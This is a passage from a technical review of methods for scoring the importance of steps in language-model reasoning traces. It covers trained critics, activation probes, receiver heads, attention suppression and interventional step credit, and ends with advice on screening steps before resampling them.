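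Du and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor results on correct responses. Incorrect responses often contain a consequential step that states the final answer, which is easy to spot. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to recognize than the steps that lead to a solution. Or the text may contain little usable information about advantage, which depends on how the model would have continued. They point out that larger critics were hardly better than small ones.

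Another of their results supports the explanation about final answers. When the outcome is the correct answer rather than the trace's own answer, the critics do at least as well, relative to chance, on correct responses as on incorrect ones. A wrong answer that the earlier steps don't support sharply raises the probability of the trace's own answer, but it barely affects the probability of the correct answer if that was already low. Changing the outcome therefore removes many of the easy cases. A more direct test would be to exclude the steps that state an answer and score the critics again.

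It is harder to tell whether the text contains little information, because the critics learned from responses to at most 150 problems and more data might improve them. With the correct answer as the outcome, scores rose from 0.028 to 0.092 as the critics got larger, so the lack of improvement with size doesn't hold for every outcome.

The critics also worked less well on long reasoning. On traces with thinking turned on, they scored 0.037 to 0.066, compared with about 0.005 for chance and a ceiling of about 0.3.

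### Reading the activations

The probes described earlier predict a model's final answer from its activations. Researchers have also trained probes to predict which steps are important, using two quite different definitions of importance.

*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* (2026) uses importance scores from resampling and reports that small probes can reliably identify important sentences from the model's activations, using many orders of magnitude less compute than rollouts. It also argues that if activations predict the scores, they probably reflect something real about the model's computation rather than an artifact of the measurement.

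A probe can't predict pure noise, so successful prediction on new traces rules out noise but not systematic error. For example, the upward bias of KL divergences tends to be largest for predictable sentences, and a probe could learn to recognize those sentences and reproduce the bias. A probe could also rely on position, because sentences near the end of a trace tend to score low. It should therefore outperform a simple predictor that uses only a sentence's position and type.

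Nikankin and colleagues define importance by which subsets of steps are enough to produce the correct answer. Their labels come from the pruning experiment described earlier, which used forced answers and no rollouts. Before deleting any steps, they used gradients to estimate how strongly each step influenced the probabilities of later ones, and labeled steps with little influence on the end of the trace as removable. They labeled the steps that remained after the deletions as important and left the deleted ones unlabeled. A step can be important in this sense and still have zero advantage.

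On a test set with equal numbers of important and removable steps, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, the probes were at least 80% accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging from the text, was at most 60% accurate. The probes used only the activations at the step itself, which can't contain information about later text, so the model's internal state already differs between the two kinds of step before any later step uses them.

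Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information about importance that the text doesn't reveal, but another of their experiments suggests a narrower conclusion. They had one model read traces written by a different model, and trained a probe on the reader's activations. It predicted the labels about as well as a probe on the writer's own activations, although the reader's only input was the text. The information is therefore in the text, at least for a model that processes it well and a probe trained to extract it. Gemini wasn't trained on the labels, and even simple text classifiers that were trained on them were more accurate.

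Gemini also did poorly in another test. When Nikankin and colleagues used its ranking to decide which steps to delete, 31% to 43% of the steps remained at the end, more than when they deleted steps in random order.

The figure of 80% also depends on the balanced test set. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 80% of important steps and 80% of the others. If a quarter of all steps are important, 57% of the steps it flags will be important. If only 2% are important, as with Du and colleagues' consequential steps, that share falls to 8%. Leaving the in-between steps unlabeled probably makes the test easier.

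### Receiver heads

A language model uses attention to draw on earlier text. For each new token, every attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the current and earlier tokens, and takes in more information from those with more weight. Bogdan and colleagues, who studied a 14-billion-parameter model with 1,920 heads, suspected that important sentences would receive attention from much of the later text.

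For each attention head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads spread this attention fairly evenly, while others, which they call *receiver heads*, concentrated it on a few sentences. They identified receiver heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far above the rest. Heads that had high kurtosis on one half of the problems tended to have it on the other half too (r = .67).

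These heads attended most to plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks, and little to calculations. The ranking by counterfactual importance was similar, except that self-checks scored low.

Attention agreed only weakly with the resampling scores for individual sentences. The rank correlation averaged .22 and was positive in 18 of 20 traces. The resampling scores measured each sentence's average effect on later sentences, so the result doesn't establish how well attention predicts an effect on the final answer. A correlation of .22 is also too weak to make attention a good filter. If both scores followed a bell-shaped distribution, the half of the sentences with the most attention would include only about two-thirds of the top tenth by effect, compared with 50% for a random half.

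A sentence's position also distorts its attention score. Late in a trace, each head divides its attention among more earlier sentences, which lowers the scores of late sentences. But these sentences are also closer to the text that follows them, which raises their scores. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason for the two effects to cancel out.

They also switched off 512 heads at a time. Switching off the strongest receiver heads lowered accuracy from 64% to 28%, while switching off other heads from the same layers lowered it to 37%. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter more than most heads. But this experiment tested only the heads, so the sentences they focus on may still have little effect on the answer.

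### Attention suppression

Bogdan and colleagues' other method is the one described earlier for mapping direct links. They hide one sentence from all later tokens, in every layer and head, and use KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions for each later sentence change. For a trace of 144 sentences, the model processes the text about 144 times but generates nothing new.

In the trace about the number of bits in 66666, this linked sentence 12, which raises the possibility of a leading zero, to sentence 66, which finally attributes the discrepancy to leading zeros. Across the 20 traces, the scores for sentence pairs had an average correlation of .20 with the resampling scores, or .34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart.

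These correlations could be low because the resampling scores are noisy. If a measure's reliability R is the correlation between two repetitions of it, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

Attention suppression involves no random sampling, so its reliability is close to 1. If the reliability of the resampling scores were 0.3, an observed correlation of .20 would correspond to a true correlation of .20/√0.3 = .37. Splitting the rollouts in half and correlating the two sets of scores would test whether the reliability is that low.

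Suppression also measures direct effects, while resampling measures total ones. Bogdan and colleagues therefore expected the two methods to agree better on nearby pairs of sentences, which have less text between them. Noise could produce the same pattern if links between neighboring sentences are stronger and so easier to measure. Regenerating only the later sentence, with the text in between held fixed, would give a direct effect to compare with suppression.

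Suppression may also be a poor proxy, because the input is so unusual or because another sentence repeats the hidden content. *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a write-up of a five-day student project on legal reasoning, also found that attention weights correlated only weakly with causal importance.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, presents a related method that doesn't use attention. It estimates how much each part of a trace affects the probability of later parts, and the number of times the model has to read the text grows only in proportion to the number of parts. Like suppression, it scores existing text, so it can't show what the model would have written instead.

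### Interventional step credit

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, change the model's weights instead of its text. Their method scores a step as follows:

1. Cut the trace just before the step and force the model to answer. Call this answer *a* and the prefix *h*.
2. Train a copy of the model to be less likely to write the step after *h*, while keeping its predictions on other traces close to the original.
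3. Measure how confident the original and the altered model are in *a* after *h*.

The score, called interventional step credit, is

c = |ℓ_original(a | h) − ℓ_altered(a | h)|

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. In the counting example, suppose the model's forced answer just before the step about zero is 34, with a probability of 55%. If unlearning the step lowers this to 20%, and the answer is a single token, the credit is |ln 0.55 − ln 0.20| = 1.01.

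The step never appears in the text during the measurement. Li and colleagues assume that the model has already partly computed its next step and its likely answer by the end of the prefix. If both depend on the same internal calculation, damaging the model's ability to write the step should also disturb the answer.

They tested the score on 50 correct traces from a 7-billion-parameter distillation of R1, deleting the lowest-scoring steps and making the model answer from the rest. Accuracy generally stayed higher than when they chose the steps by attention or entropy, especially when they deleted most of the trace. In another test, unlearning high-credit steps changed the model's answer much more often than unlearning low-credit ones. This is weaker evidence, because a step gets high credit when unlearning it changes the model's confidence in its answer. Accuracy on 25 unrelated questions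 was similar after both kinds of unlearning, so unlearning high-credit steps hadn't simply damaged the model more.

Li and colleagues also trained a smaller model to predict which steps have high credit, and used its predictions to teach the 7-billion-parameter model to reason more briefly. The larger model's average response on six mathematics benchmarks shrank from 6,557 tokens to 2,491, while its accuracy rose from 69.4% to 73.9%. Much of the improvement came from rewarding short, correct responses, since an earlier method with a similar reward but no step credit reached 73.7% with 4,233 tokens. The credit scores therefore seem to have helped the model drop unnecessary steps.

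None of these experiments compared the credit with rollouts, so it is unclear whether high-credit steps are the ones that change the answer a trace reaches. One reason to expect differences is that if the forced answer before a crucial insight is wrong, the credit measures how much that wrong answer depends on the insight, which may be very little. The credit also has no sign, and its accuracy depends on how well the training removes one step without affecting others.

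### Screening first, then resampling

Measures that take little compute are best used to decide where to run rollouts. For incorrect responses, a trained critic is a reasonable way to choose if someone has already resampled similar traces from the same model. Critics perform much worse on correct responses, where running rollouts at every tenth sentence may be a better way to choose, although it will miss a change that reverses between sampled sentences.

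Suppose a screen flags five sentences in a 144-sentence trace. The researcher could test these and five others picked at random, with 392 rollouts just before and just after each sentence. This takes 7,840 rollouts, about half as many as running 100 per sentence across the whole trace, and can detect jumps of 0.10 instead of 0.20. The random sentences help estimate how often the screen misses important ones. Five from one trace are too few for this, but a hundred from twenty traces give a rough estimate.

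The final estimate for any selected step should come only from rollouts that weren't used to select it. If the researcher screened with a critic or probe trained on other problems, all the rollouts meet this condition. If the screen used a few rollouts per prefix, the researcher should leave those out of the estimate, even if they were smoothed.

Steps chosen this way shouldn't be used to compare types of step. Receiver heads select a disproportionate number of plans, so a study that resampled only the selected sentences would find many influential plans and few influential calculations, whatever the true proportions were. The comparison should use the random sentences, which don't have this bias.
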